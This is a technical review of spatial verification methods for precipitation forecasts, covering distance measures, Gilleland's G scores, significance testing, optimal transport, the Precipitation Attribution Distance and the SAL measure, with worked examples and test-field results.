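*A novel set of geometric verification test fields* (2020) presents about 50 binary fields, drawn on a grid of 200 by 200 cells for the second phase of the intercomparison project. The fields include circles, ellipses, scattered rain, holes, noise, and empty and full maps. The basic circle has a radius of 20 cells. Francis and colleagues later computed transport scores for the same fields. The values below come from *Test Fields and Comparisons for Distance-based Spatial Forecast Verification Methods* (Gilleland, Skok and colleagues, 2019).

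| Observed | Forecast | Hausdorff | Centroid | MED from observed | MED from forecast | Baddeley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One circle | Same circle, shifted 40 cells | 40.2 | 40.0 | 21.9 | 21.9 | 28.3 to 31.0 |
| One circle | Much larger circle, same centre | 43.4 | 0 | 0 | 21.7 | 38.1 |
| One circle | Three circles, each 40 cells away | 40.2 | 13 | 10.7 | 21.9 | 29.3 |
| Two circles | Both shifted, in opposite directions | 28.4 | 0 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 18.8 |
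| Scattered rain | Scattered rain in the same area | 9.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Scattered rain | Scattered rain about 100 cells away | 104.4 | 99.1 | 70.6 | 70.0 | 63.4 |

For a single shifted circle, the Hausdorff and centroid distances give the true displacement of 40 cells. MED gives 22 because it measures from each cell to the nearest edge of the other circle, not to the corresponding cell. Baddeley's delta ranges from 28.3 to 31.0 for three pairs of circles that differ only in their position on the map. It averages over the whole grid, so the result depends on how much of the map lies on each side of the circles. A cut-off reduces this effect.

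Over-forecasting can lower the MED from observed. With three forecast circles instead of one, it falls from 21.9 to 10.7, because more of the observed circle now has a forecast event nearby. The Hausdorff distance does not change, although the forecast event covers three times the correct area. A forecast with the event in every cell would have a MED from observed of 0. Under-forecasting can lower the MED from forecast, for example when a forecaster predicts the event only in the cell most likely to have it. A report therefore needs to give both values, along with the frequency bias.

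The centroid distance fails when errors cancel. It is zero for the two circles that move in opposite directions and for the circle inside a much larger one. In *Distance-based Spatial Verification*, Gilleland and Dorninger give a pair of ellipses with a centroid distance of 0, a Hausdorff distance of 40.2 and a MED of 13.3 in both directions. In another test, one field has an event cell in each corner of the map and the other has one in the middle of each side. The centroid distance is again zero, although the nearest events are about 100 cells apart.

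Scattered rain causes few problems for the four measures. All four give small distances between two random patterns in the same area, even if few of their cells coincide, and all four rise steeply when one pattern moves 100 cells away.

The displacement of a hole in the event area is harder to measure. Suppose rain covers the whole map except for a dry circle of radius 20 cells, and the forecast puts that hole 40 cells away. By the formulas, the Hausdorff distance is about 20, both MED values are about 0.2, Baddeley's delta is about 2 and the centroid distance is 1.3. The first three stay almost the same if the forecast hole moves further away, because the rain nearest to any cell in a hole is at the hole's own edge. Measuring the hole's displacement requires defining dryness as the event.

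Noise can make a bad forecast look better. In the test, scattering random event cells over two maps with widely separated circles lowered MED by about 10 cells, because many cells now had a noise cell nearby. A single stray cell far from everything else instead raised the Hausdorff distance, as in the small example above.

None of the measures handled empty fields well. The distance to the nearest event does not exist if there is no event, so most comparisons with an empty field are undefined. This includes comparisons between two empty fields, even though they represent a perfect forecast of a dry day. Some programs substitute a large number for the missing distance. The score then depends on that number and can change drastically when one event cell appears.

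According to METplus' *Grid-Stat Tool*, the software calculates distance maps once for the full domain, so a storm outside the region being scored can change that region's score.

### Gilleland's G and Gβ

Gilleland designed two further measures mainly to cope with empty and nearly empty maps. Both start from the product of two quantities:

y₁ = n_F + n_O − 2n_FO

y₂ = n_O × MED from observed + n_F × MED from forecast

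Here n_FO is the number of cells with an event in both fields, so y₁ is simply the misses plus the false alarms. The other factor, y₂, adds up the distances from all event cells in each field to the nearest event in the other. With y = y₁y₂, the measures are

G = y^(1/3)

Gβ = max(1 − y/β, 0)

G is 0 for a perfect forecast and has no upper limit. Gβ is 1 for a perfect forecast and falls to 0 for a forecast at least as bad as the user's worst case. β is the value of y in that worst case. Gilleland suggests β = N²/2 for large events, which is 5,000 on the 10 by 10 grid, where N = 100. The exact block with a stray cell has y = 1 × 7 = 7 and a Gβ of 0.999, while the shifted block has y = 18 × 54 = 972 and a Gβ of 0.81.

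Two empty fields have y = 0 and therefore a perfect score. If only one field is empty, the distance to it is set to a large number D, and the sum over the empty field's cells is zero. In the tests with β = N²/2, an empty map scored almost exactly 1 when compared with a map containing one event cell, and 0 when compared with a full map.

G requires a choice of D whenever one field is empty, although Gilleland describes it as free of user choices. Suppose the observed event has n cells. An empty forecast has y = n²D. A forecast that places the same event at an average distance m from the observed one, with no overlap, has y = 4n²m, so it scores better than the empty forecast only if m is less than D/4. Gilleland mentions N as a possible value for D. N is 40,000 on the test grid, so this choice would favour the displaced event wherever it was. An empty map compared with one circle scored 0.36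 with β = N², which implies a D of roughly 600 cells. With D = N, the score would have been 0.

In the circle tests, G and Gβ did not depend on where the shapes lay on the map. Two forecasts for the same observed circle were a large solid circle that covered it and a ring that surrounded it. Baddeley's delta was about the same for both, while G was 1,368 for the solid circle and 1,232 for the ring. Gβ did not separate them either, because both were bad enough to score 0. Neither G nor Gβ improved when part of a forecast was correct. A forecast that places one of two circles perfectly and shifts the other scores the same as a forecast of a single shifted circle, because a correct circle adds nothing to either factor.

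The noise tests give reason to doubt Gilleland's further claim that forecasters cannot hedge these measures by changing how often they forecast the event. For two separated circles, Gβ rose from 0.65 to 0.87 when both fields had random noise. Adding one event cell at the centre of the missed circle raised it from 0.65 to 0.76. That cell reduces the average distance from the observed circle to the forecast from about 38 cells to 13, while barely increasing the number of false alarms. A misplaced cell lowers the score very little, so a forecaster could improve the score by adding isolated cells across every area where the event might occur.

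### Choosing β

Gβ values have little meaning without β. The default β, N²/2, depends on the size of the map and the fineness of the grid. Halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells in every area by 4 and all distances by 2, so y₁ grows by a factor of 4, y₂ by 8 and y by 32. N² grows by a factor of only 16, so the deduction from the perfect score doubles. Two touching circles of radius 20 score about 0.83 on the test grid but would score about 0.65 on a grid twice as fine. If dry land were instead added to make the map twice as wide and twice as high, they would score 0.99. For this reason, METplus reports Gβ only for the full domain and not for regions within it.

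The default is also very lenient for small events. One test pair has several small circles totalling 362 cells in each field, with an average gap of 35 cells. This pair had the best G score of all the circle comparisons, although its gap was among the largest, and Gβ with β = N²/2 also indicated a good match.

For small, dangerous storms, Gilleland proposes setting β to a storm area multiplied by a displacement that would be too large. An area of 200 cells and a distance of 20 cells give β = 4,000. The METplus manual offers similar advice as a starting point. This rule is far too strict, because the area enters both factors of y but enters β only once. If the forecast shifts a storm of 14 by 14 cells by one cell, y is 784 and Gβ is 0.80. With a shift of two cells, y is 4,704 and Gβ is already 0, even though the user named 20 cells as the limit. For Gβ to reach 0 only at a shift of 20 cells,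 β would have to be about 2.1 million.

A safer method is to draw the worst acceptable forecast, calculate its y and use that as β. For ranking several forecasts, METplus recommends a β between N and N²/2, where the scores are neither all 0 nor all close to 1. Printed values are worth checking, because Gilleland's article in one place gives N²/2 for the 200 by 200 grid as 20,000, when the correct value is 800 million.

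### What thresholding removes

All these measures work on binary fields, so they ignore how far a value is above or below the threshold. With a threshold of 10 mm, forecasts of 11 mm and 100 mm count equally as events, while 9.9 mm does not count. Using several thresholds recovers some of this information.

Gilleland also tried adding a term for the amounts to Gβ. The values within the forecast and observed event areas are each sorted from lowest to highest, and the term is the correlation between the two sorted lists. The combined score is a weighted average of this correlation and Gβ. The correlation is nearly always high because both lists rise. It is also unaffected by scale, so a forecast with exactly half the observed rain everywhere gets a perfect correlation of 1.

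In one case over central Europe in June 2007, the sorted amounts agreed fairly well, but many of the paired values were more than 500 km apart. Gilleland accepts that comparing amounts is meaningless at such distances. The location score, the frequency bias and the error in the average amount, reported separately, are easier to interpret than the combined number.

### Is the difference between two forecasts more than chance?

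A forecast with a lower distance or error is not necessarily better, since the difference may be due to chance. Ordinary significance tests usually assume independent data, but Gilleland and Brown (2015) point out in *The Spatial Prediction Comparison Test* that this assumption is generally wrong for atmospheric models. If a forecast is wrong in one cell, it is probably wrong in the next, so 10,000 cells provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent trials.

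Hering and Genton introduced the spatial prediction comparison test in 2011 to deal with this, adapting a test that economists use for time series. It begins with a loss, such as the absolute error, for each forecast in each cell. The difference between the losses gives a new field:

D(s) = loss of forecast 1 at s − loss of forecast 2 at s

The null hypothesis is that D averages zero over the map. The test statistic is

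S = mean of D / √(mean of C(h))

where C(h) is the covariance of D between two cells a distance h apart, averaged over all pairs of cells. If the null hypothesis is true, S approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

*Test for Equal Predictive Ability on Average Over a Regularly Gridded Space*, part of the documentation for the R package SpatialVx, describes four steps. The user calculates D, measures how the differences between its values grow with distance, fits a smooth curve to that relation to obtain C(h), and then calculates S. The software fits C(h) = σ² exp(−h/r), where σ is the standard deviation of D and r determines how quickly the correlation decreases with distance.

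The correction can be large. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells with σ = 1, the standard error of the mean of D would be 0.01 if the cells were independent, but it is about 0.12 with r = 5 cells. A mean difference of 0.05 would then be 0.4 standard errors from zero instead of 5, and would no longer be statistically significant.

The test does not require the losses to follow a particular distribution, but it assumes that D has no remaining trend across the map and that its covariance depends only on the separation between cells. If one model is better over mountains and the other over the sea, the user has to estimate that pattern and remove it first.

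With absolute or squared error as the loss, the test is still subject to the double penalty. *Testing competing precipitation forecasts accurately and efficiently* (Gilleland, 2013) therefore introduced two other losses, one based on distance maps and one based on warping one field to fit the other. The distance-map loss in a cell is |d(s, F) − d(s, O)|, the same difference that Baddeley's delta averages. For rain forecasts, the new losses gave results consistent with those of other spatial methods.

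In *Loss functions for the spatial prediction comparison test (SPCT)*, Gilleland warns that forecasters can easily hedge the distance-map loss when there are many correct negatives, and that the test probably has little power with a large cut-off. One likely reason is that a single misplaced storm changes the distance map over a wide area, so the losses are strongly correlated and provide little independent evidence. The software's cut-off also differs from Baddeley's. According to its documentation, the software sets differences above the cut-off to zero, which would count the worst errors as perfect agreement. Capping them at the cut-off would avoid this.

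A significant result applies only to the maps in the test. It can show that one model placed the rain better on a particular day, but not that the model will do so next month. In *Testing competing models on spatial fields* (2013), Gilleland left open how to extend the test to many dates.

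## Earth Mover's Distance and optimal transport

The Earth Mover's Distance (EMD) needs no threshold, so it keeps the amounts that the measures in the last section discard. It is the smallest total of amount times distance moved that turns the forecast field into the observed one. To measure displacement, forecast rain must be matched to observed rain, and the EMD uses the matching with the smallest total. Lledó, Skok and Haiden (2023), in *Estimating location errors in precipitation forecasts with the Wasserstein and Attribution distances*, propose it at ECMWF because RMSE gives a near miss and a distant one the same score. A measure for forecasts of armed conflict builds on the same idea.

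### Transport plans

A transport plan lists the amount π_ij that moves from each forecast cell i to each observed cell j. It has to satisfy three conditions:

π_ij ≥ 0

Σ_j π_ij = f_i, so all the rain in forecast cell i goes somewhere

Σ_i π_ij = o_j, so observed cell j receives exactly what fell there

If d_ij is the distance between the two cells, the plan costs

Σ_i Σ_j π_ij d_ij

The EMD is the lowest cost of any valid plan. Dividing it by the total amount of rain gives the average distance the rain has to move, in cells or kilometres. Gaspard Monge posed the problem in 1781 for moving soil, and Leonid Kantorovich later allowed a plan to split the contents of one cell among several destinations.

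For example, a row of three cells might have a forecast of 5, 1 and 0 mm and observations of 1, 2 and 3 mm. The table gives three valid plans.

| Move | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in cell 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cell 1 to cell 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Cell 1 to cell 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Stays in cell 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell 2 to cell 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cell 2 to cell 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Amount × distance | 7 | 7 | 9 |
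| Amount × squared distance | 13 | 11 | 15 |

No plan can bring the total of rain moved times distance below 7. Cell 1 has 4 mm too much, so at least 4 mm must move from cell 1 to cell 2. Cell 3 lacks 3 mm, so at least 3 mm must move from cell 2 to cell 3. The EMD is therefore 4 + 3 = 7, and the 6 mm of rain moves 7/6, or about 1.2 cells, on average. By the same argument, the EMD for any row of cells is the sum of the absolute differences between the two fields' running totals, counted from the left.

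A map has no such shortcut. A grid of 200 by 200 cells has 1.6 billion possible moves, and the time that exact methods need grows with the cube of the number of cells.

If a forecast puts an event of the right shape and amount d cells out of place, the EMD is exactly d, whether or not the forecast and observed events overlap. For the 3 by 3 block of rain, the EMD is 1, 2, 4 and 7 for shifts of 1, 2, 4 and 7 cells, while the squared error is the same for the last two. Moving every cell by d is one valid plan, and no plan can do better, because the average distance moved is never less than the distance between the centroids. The EMD can be larger than the centroid distance. When two circles shift by 28 cells in opposite directions, the centroid distance is 0, but the EMD is 28, which is correct.

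### Plain and squared distance

The EMD is one of the Wasserstein distances. *Learning low-dimensional representations of ensemble forecast fields using autoencoder-based methods* (2025) defines the p-Wasserstein distance as the lowest total transport cost, where the cost of moving one unit is the distance moved to the power p. Many texts then take the p-th root, which turns the result back into a distance. The EMD has p = 1, and several of the weather scores below use p = 2.

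In the three-cell example, plans A and B tie under plain distance, but squared distance favours plan B, which replaces one long move with two short ones. The choice of distance also affects the score for a displaced gap in the rain. If one wet cell in a dry row is three cells out of place, moving it gives a total of 3 under plain distance and 9 under squared distance. If one dry cell in a wet row is three cells out of place, three wet cells can each shift by one, which gives a total of 3 under both. Plain distance penalises a displaced gap as much as a displaced storm, because rain already in the right place can stay there, whereas squared distance penalises the gap less.

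Studies that report a Wasserstein distance do not all measure the same thing. *Learning low-dimensional representations* also calculates a 1-Wasserstein distance between two ensembles at each grid point, by sorting the values in each and comparing them in order. This measures how far probability must move between values within a cell, so it makes no allowance for displacement on the map.

### Too much or too little rain

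A transport plan exists only if both fields have the same total. If the totals differ, the simplest remedy is to rescale the fields, for example by dividing each by its sum. A forecast with twice the observed amount everywhere then gets a perfect score.

Earth Mover's Distance is still sensitive to an error in the size of the event area after rescaling. If a circle of uniform rain is centred inside another whose radius is ten cells larger, the rescaled rain has to move 6.7 cells on average. The smoothing-based measure in *A New Spatial Distance Metric for Verification of Precipitation* gives about 6 cells for such a pair.

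But rescaling can turn an error in amount into a false error in location. Suppose 80 units of rain fall in the tropics and 20 in Europe, and the forecast has 100 and 20, all in the right places. Scaling the forecast down to a total of 100 leaves 83.3 units in the tropics and 16.7 in Europe, so the optimal plan moves 3.3 units from the tropics to Europe. If the two regions are 5,000 km apart, the average distance over all 100 units is 167 km.

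Unbalanced transport keeps the original totals and charges for creating or removing rain. Francis and colleagues use half the squared distance as the cost of a move, and their simpler version adds a charge ρ for each unit that has no partner:

cost = Σ π_ij d_ij²/2 + ρ × (unmatched forecast rain + unmatched observed rain)

They call √(2ρ) the reach and describe it as roughly the distance beyond which removing rain costs less than moving it. For a single displaced event, that distance is exactly √2 (about 1.41) times the reach, because moving one unit of rain over a distance d costs d²/2, while leaving it unmatched costs 2ρ, or ρ for the unmatched unit in each field. An empty forecast leaves only the observed unit unmatched and costs ρ, so the displaced forecast beats it only if d is less than the reach. Beyond 1.41 times the reach, the displaced forecast costs twice as much as the empty one,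 which is the double penalty again.

Francis and colleagues also test a more gradual charge, based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. With this charge, minimising the cost for one displaced unit gives

2ρ × (1 − exp(−d²/2R²))

where R is the reach. This has the same form as the Image Euclidean Distance with σ equal to the reach, so the limit for beating an empty map is again 1.18 times that width.

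| Displacement ÷ reach | Sharp charge | Gradual charge | Empty forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 1.44 | 1.03 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.00 | 1.35 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.73 | 1 |

The costs in the table are in units of ρ. In one test, Francis and colleagues shifted a circle by 80 cells and set the reach to 71. The sharp charge removed only 14 per cent of the rain, and the gradual charge removed 46 per cent. The whole circle should have been removed if removing rain always had a lower cost than moving it beyond the reach. The 14 per cent fits a limit of 1.41 × 71 = 100 cells.

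### Fast approximations

Entropic regularisation makes the problem easier by adding a term that favours spread-out plans. For fields that each add up to 1, the new cost is

Σ π_ij c_ij + ε Σ π_ij log( π_ij / (f_i o_j) )

where c_ij is the cost of moving one unit and ε sets the strength of the extra term. The best plan now has a simple form:

π_ij = a_i b_j f_i o_j exp(−c_ij/ε)

The Sinkhorn algorithm finds the factors a and b by adjusting them alternately. It adjusts a so that the plan takes the right amount from every forecast cell, then adjusts b so that every observed cell receives the right amount. Adjusting b slightly changes the amounts taken from the forecast cells, so the algorithm repeats both steps until the changes are negligible. In unbalanced transport, each step only partly corrects the amounts.

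The exponential is never zero, so some rain moves even when the forecast is perfect. Suppose both fields have half their rain in each of two cells, the cost of moving one unit between the cells is 1, and ε is also 1. The amount that moves is exp(−1) = 0.37 times the amount that stays, so 27 per cent of the rain moves unnecessarily. With the extra term included, the total cost is 0.38 instead of 0.

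The Sinkhorn divergence removes this bias by subtracting what each field costs when compared with itself. If U is the regularised cost, then

S(f, o) = U(f, o) − ½U(f, f) − ½U(o, o)

For identical fields, the three terms cancel and the result is 0. The unbalanced version adds ε/2 times the squared difference between the two totals. Francis and colleagues print the sum of the totals instead of their difference, which must be a misprint, because identical fields would then not score 0.

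The correction applies to the score and to the average direction in which each cell's rain moves, but the transport plan stays blurred. When the cost c is half the squared distance, exp(−c/ε) is a Gaussian of width √ε. Francis and colleagues chose values of ε that give a blur of about 14 cells on the geometric test fields and 19 cells (76 km) on real rain over the United States. They do not treat ε as a free choice, since a finer grid allows a smaller value.

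On one graphics card, the algorithm took an average of 2.2 seconds for fields of 40,000 points and 37 seconds for about 300,000. Part of this speed depends on a regular grid, where the exponential of a squared distance splits into a horizontal and a vertical factor, so two short sums replace one long one.

Seiya Nishizawa had already applied the same unbalanced, regularised form of optimal transport to rain in 2024 and tested it on the misplaced and stretched ellipses from the intercomparison project. According to Francis and colleagues, no one, including Nishizawa, had corrected for the entropic bias in rain verification. Without the correction, a score above zero can come from the blur introduced by the regularisation as well as from forecast error.

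### What the Sinkhorn divergence detects

Francis and colleagues tried both penalties on the geometric test fields, usually with a reach of 283 cells on a map 200 cells wide. At that setting, almost any two cells are close enough to match. One unit of surplus rain incurs a penalty of 40,000, compared with 800 for moving one unit 40 cells. When the two fields' totals differ, that difference therefore dominates the result.

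For a single displaced circle, doubling the displacement roughly quadrupled the score, as expected for squared distance. Unlike Baddeley's delta, the score did not depend on where the circles were on the map. If a forecast placed one of two circles correctly, that circle added nothing to the score, so partial success was rewarded. A forecast of three circles scored worse than one with a single displaced circle, although it had a lower mean error distance from the observed circle.

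The method does not identify rotation. It matches a turned ellipse to the original by squeezing it in one direction and stretching it in the other. It also does not directly show that one event lies entirely inside another. A user can check the individual moves for this, but their average is of little help because opposite moves cancel.

Adding noise, either one distant cell or random cells over 0.1 per cent of the map, barely changed the score of a displaced circle, whereas one stray cell can determine the Hausdorff distance. For two random patterns of scattered rain in the same area, the gradual penalty for unequal totals gave a low score, while the sharp penalty gave a high one because their totals differed slightly. Francis and colleagues therefore prefer the gradual penalty when the totals differ, and see advantages in the sharp one after rescaling.

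Empty maps still need separate treatment. With the sharp charge, the score for comparing an empty map with any other is ρ times the other map's total. With the gradual charge, Francis and colleagues give this comparison a score of zero, the same as for a perfect forecast, but by their own formula it should again be ρ times the total.

They also tested real rain with known errors. The intercomparison project had moved one rain field by 5.8 cells, then doubled the displacement four times, up to 93 cells. The average move was close to the true displacement for small shifts but less accurate for large ones, partly because rain had left the map and the totals no longer matched. The median move stayed closer. Two further fields combined the third displacement with an error in amount. One had all values multiplied by 1.5, which made its total 44 per cent too high, and the other had 1.27 mm subtracted,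 which made its total 32 per cent too low. With the sharp charge, the multiplied field always scored worse, but with the gradual charge and a small reach, the order could reverse. Studies should therefore report results for more than one reach.

### Can forecasters hedge it?

Francis and colleagues conclude that forecasters cannot hedge these scores, because enlarging an event to increase its overlap with the observations made the score worse. In one comparison, an ellipse of the right size in the wrong place scored better than a much larger or smaller one that overlapped the observed event.

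This rules out one kind of hedging, at a reach wider than the map. It doesn't rule out leaving the storm off the map. A forecaster who expects to misplace a storm by more than the reach gets a lower expected cost from an empty forecast under the sharp charge, as the single-event table shows. With the gradual charge, understating the storm also pays. If a forecast has c times the observed amount at a distance d, its cost in units of ρ is

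1 + c − 2√c × exp(−d²/2R²)

The cost is lowest when the forecast amount is a fraction c = exp(−d²/R²) of the true amount, where d is the displacement and R is the reach. This fraction is less than 1 for any displaced event. At a displacement equal to the reach, reducing the forecast to 37 per cent of the true amount lowers the cost from 0.79 to 0.63. At half that displacement, the best reduction lowers it only from 0.24 to 0.22. A reach much larger than the usual position error therefore limits the benefit of under-forecasting, but gives more weight to errors in the total amount.

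### Comparison with expert ratings

A panel of scientists rated three models' rain forecasts for the nine real cases from spring 2005. Averaged over the nine days, the Sinkhorn divergence ranked the models in the same order as the panel, with both charges. But three models have only six possible orders, so a score unrelated to the ratings would match the panel's average order one time in six.

On individual days, the rank correlation between the score and the ratings was low and sometimes negative. Francis and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the panel's average ratings differed little between the models. The results are weak evidence that transport scores match people's judgements of rain maps.

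The disagreements still help show what drives the score. On 19 May, all three models forecast far too much rain. On 25 May, the model that the panel rated best on average missed a feature in the north-west, as did one of the others. The optimal transport plan therefore filled in the missing rain from the next nearest feature, which was far away. This made the average move large, even though the actual error was a missing storm.

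A fourth dataset, from the Alps on 20–22 June 2007, had no expert ratings. Francis and colleagues used it to compare a Swiss model with a Canadian one, with a reach of either 1.4 or 0.14 times the size of the region. The Swiss model had the lower average cost for hourly rain with the gradual charge. For six-hour totals, the two models were about equal at the larger reach, and the Canadian model did better at the smaller one. The ranking depended on the reach and also on the accumulation period, because longer totals hide timing errors.

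The Swiss model got its best six-hour score at noon on 21 June. Its rain total was close to the observed one only because it forecast an intense storm entering from the northern edge of the map, and it matched the area of the observed rain no better than the Canadian model did. A score that combines location and amount can therefore be good even when the wrong storms produce the correct total. Francis and colleagues recommend plotting the cost of moving rain separately from the imbalance.

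### The Precipitation Attribution Distance

Even the Sinkhorn algorithm is too slow for a global weather model with millions of cells. Gregor Skok therefore developed a simpler approximation, the Precipitation Attribution Distance (PAD), which matches randomly chosen rain in one field to the nearest rain in the other (Skok, 2023, *Using the Precipitation Attribution Distance for localized verification*). The aim of this line of work is a distance that needs no threshold and comes close to the displacement a person would see (Skok, 2022, *Spatial Distance Metrics for Verification of Precipitation*).

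The calculation starts by rescaling both fields to the same total. It then picks a random rainy cell in the first field, finds the nearest rainy cell in the second, and matches as much rain as both cells contain. It records the amount a and the distance d and subtracts the amount from both cells. The next step starts from a random cell in the second field, and the two steps alternate until no rain is left. PAD is the average distance, weighted by amount:

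PAD = Σ a_k d_k / Σ a_k

Each step empties at least one cell, so the procedure always finishes. A search tree finds the nearest cell quickly, and the total time grows only slightly faster than the number of cells. If both fields use the same grid, it is best to match overlapping rain first, at zero distance.

PAD can't be lower than the average distance given by the exact EMD, because its matches form a valid transport plan, but it can be higher. Suppose equal amounts of rain fall at km 0 and km 4, and the forecast puts them at km 3 and km 12. If the procedure starts at km 0, it matches 0 with 3 and 4 with 12, for an average of 5.5 km, which is the best possible. If it starts at km 4, it matches 4 with 3 and then 0 with 12, for an average of 6.5 km. In fields with more than about 1,000 rainy cells, the random order of matching has a negligible effect. For smaller fields, one can repeat the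 calculation and keep the lowest result.

*Spatial verification of global precipitation forecasts*, by Skok and Lledó, extends PAD to the globe. They multiply each value by the area of its cell so that the method matches volumes of water. Like Skok and Kosovelj, they search for neighbours by straight-line distance through the Earth. Comparing two fields with 6.6 million points takes one to two minutes on a single processor core.

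The global version leaves out the rescaling, because rescaling creates false regional errors like those in the example with Europe and the tropics. It also does not match rain more than 3,000 km apart. Without this limit, the last unmatched rain can be paired with rain more than 10,000 km away. In a nine-day forecast for 11 October 2022, the limit reduced PAD from 786 to 585 km and left only about 5 per cent of the rain unmatched.

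### Location errors in ECMWF forecasts

Skok and Lledó applied the method to seven years of ECMWF's six-hour rain forecasts, from June 2016 to May 2023. Their results for the evening of 21 September 2019, when the observed rain totalled 407 km³, show how the different outputs relate to each other.

| Forecast made | PAD (km) | Overlap with observed rain | Error in total (km³) | Unmatched rain in both fields (km³) |
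|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day ahead | 202 | 59% | +8.7 | 29 |
| 3 days ahead | 292 | 49% | +8.4 | 32 |
| 5 days ahead | 376 | 39% | −17.4 | 33 |
| 9 days ahead | 638 | 28% | −23.0 | 54 |

From day five to day nine, PAD rises by 70 per cent, while the overlap, which does not measure how far the rain is misplaced, falls by less than a third.

Over the seven years, the average PAD rose from about 230 km one day ahead to 495 km nine days ahead in the tropics, and from about 130 to 675 km in the middle latitudes. One-day forecasts place the large weather systems of the middle latitudes better than tropical storms, but those systems can travel far in nine days, while the tropical rain belt stays roughly where it is. RMSE grew much less, because it already penalised the small displacements on day one almost in full. It also differed strongly between regions, mainly because some get more rain than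 others.

Skok and Lledó tested nine regions at four forecast lengths for trends in PAD. They found thirteen significant improvements and one deterioration, which was in one-day forecasts for the northern middle latitudes. At the 10 per cent significance level they used, chance would produce about four significant results in 36 tests, so most of the improvements are probably real, though the regions overlap and the tests are not independent. The global improvements were small, around 1 km per year for forecasts three and five days ahead. RMSE showed hardly any improvements and many deteriorations over the same period.

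The matches can also be examined for particular places or intensities. Rain over mountains had smaller location errors, because the terrain fixes where it falls. For heavy rain in the tropics, PAD fell by up to 15 km per year. Over central Africa, more than 20 per cent of the rain forecast one day ahead was unmatched, which suggests that the model produced too much rain there.

These figures probably overstate ECMWF's accuracy, because Skok and Lledó, like Skok and Kosovelj, used the same model's short-range forecasts in place of observed rain. Errors that the model always makes therefore cancel out.

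### Reading PAD with the unmatched rain

With a limit on the matching distance, a worse forecast can get a better PAD. Suppose a forecast puts half of the rain in the right place and the other half in a storm 2,900 km from where it should be. PAD is 1,450 km. If the storm is 3,100 km away instead, the method leaves it unmatched and PAD falls to 0. The error then shows up only in the fraction of unmatched rain, which is half in each field.

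Without rescaling, forecasters can also lower PAD by changing the amount of rain. A forecast with very heavy rain everywhere would have a PAD of 0, because all the observed rain would be matched within its own cell. Skok and Lledó multiplied the forecast for the 11 October 2022 case by various factors, and separately added or subtracted a constant. Both kinds of change lowered PAD and increased the unmatched rain. They suggest multiplying PAD by a penalty such as (1 + relative error in the total)³, which removed the advantage in this one case.

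Their rule for comparing two forecasts is stricter. One forecast counts as better only if it has a lower PAD and less unmatched rain, or if it is better on one measure and about equal on the other. When the two measures disagree, neither forecast counts as better.

Smoothing a forecast improves its PAD less than its RMSE, and can make PAD worse. For a single displaced circle, smoothing always raised PAD, since it moves some rain closer to the right place but other rain further away. For the October case, smoothing raised PAD at one and three days ahead and lowered it slightly at longer lead times. It lowered RMSE noticeably at all lead times, at least at first.

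The 3,000 km limit also affects the results. PAD was about 15 per cent lower with a limit of 2,000 km and about 15 per cent higher with 4,000 km. The order of the regions and forecast lengths didn't change, and no significant trend changed direction, but the number of significant improvements for land areas in Europe varied between one and three.

### A little rain far away

An otherwise accurate forecast that puts one small shower far from its true location can have the same average transport distance as a forecast that displaces every storm slightly. Moving 1 per cent of the rain 500 km gives an average of 0.01 × 500 = 5 km, the same as moving all of it 5 km.

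Squaring the distance gives the stray shower far more weight. The first forecast then scores 0.01 × 500² = 2,500 km² and the second 5² = 25 km², so the forecast that places 99 per cent of the rain perfectly scores a hundred times worse. On a global map the effect can be large even with unsquared distance. If 1 per cent of the rain is matched with rain 10,000 km away, that adds 100 km to the average, compared with a typical one-day PAD of 130 km in the middle latitudes.

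The distribution of distances distinguishes the two cases. In the first, 99 per cent of the rain stays where it is, so the median distance is 0, whereas in the second all the rain moves 5 km. Reporting the median and the share of rain that moves more than, say, 100 km alongside the average lets readers tell these errors apart.

### Forecasting a place where the storm never strikes

Transport scores also create a problem when the position of a storm is uncertain. Suppose a storm will strike at km 0 or km 10 of a coastline, with equal chance, and the forecaster must put it at one point x. The expected cost under squared distance is

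½x² + ½(10 − x)²

The expected squared distance is 50 at x = 0 or x = 10 and lowest at x = 5, where it is 25, so the best-scoring forecast puts the storm at a place where it will certainly not strike. Under plain distance, the expected distance is ½x + ½(10 − x) = 5 for every point from 0 to 10, which favours neither the midpoint nor the two possible places.

This indifference holds only along a line. If the storm is equally likely to strike any of three towns 10 km from each other, a forecast at one of them has an expected plain distance of (0 + 10 + 10)/3 = 6.7 km, while a forecast at the centre of the triangle is 5.8 km from every town. On a map, plain distance can therefore also give a better expected score to a forecast for a place where the storm never strikes.

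The EMD is not a proper score for a map of probabilities, because a forecaster can improve the expected score by leaving out the less likely location. Suppose a storm has a 60 per cent chance of striking at km 0 and a 40 per cent chance of striking at km 10, and the forecaster divides the rain between the two places in those proportions. The forecast rain must move 4 km on average if the storm strikes at km 0 and 6 km if it strikes at km 10, so the expected EMD is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.8 km. Putting all the rain at km 0 reduces the expected EMD to 0.4 × 10 = 4 km.

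## Matching objects and warping fields

A transport plan matches rain between individual grid cells and may split one storm among several others. Forecasters usually want to know whether the model predicted a particular storm, and whether the predicted storm was too far east, too large or too weak. Feature-based methods and field deformation, also called warping, address these questions more directly.

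### Structure, amplitude and location

*SAL* (Wernli, Paulat and colleagues, 2008) introduced a measure with three components, structure (S), amplitude (A) and location (L), for rain in a fixed area such as a river catchment. An object is a connected group of cells above a threshold of 1/15 of the highest value in the field. The software described in *Spatial Verification in harp* (Deckmyn, Mets and Yazgi, 2024) still uses this threshold.

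The amplitude component compares the average rain over the whole area, M, in the forecast and the observations:

A = (M_f − M_o) / ½(M_f + M_o)

It runs from −2 to 2, and a forecast with twice the observed rain scores 0.67.

The structure component uses the total rain q_n in each object and its peak value p_n. Their ratio is large for wide, flat objects and small for narrow, peaked ones. V is the average of these ratios, weighted by the rain in each object:

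V = Σ q_n(q_n/p_n) / Σ q_n

S = (V_f − V_o) / ½(V_f + V_o)

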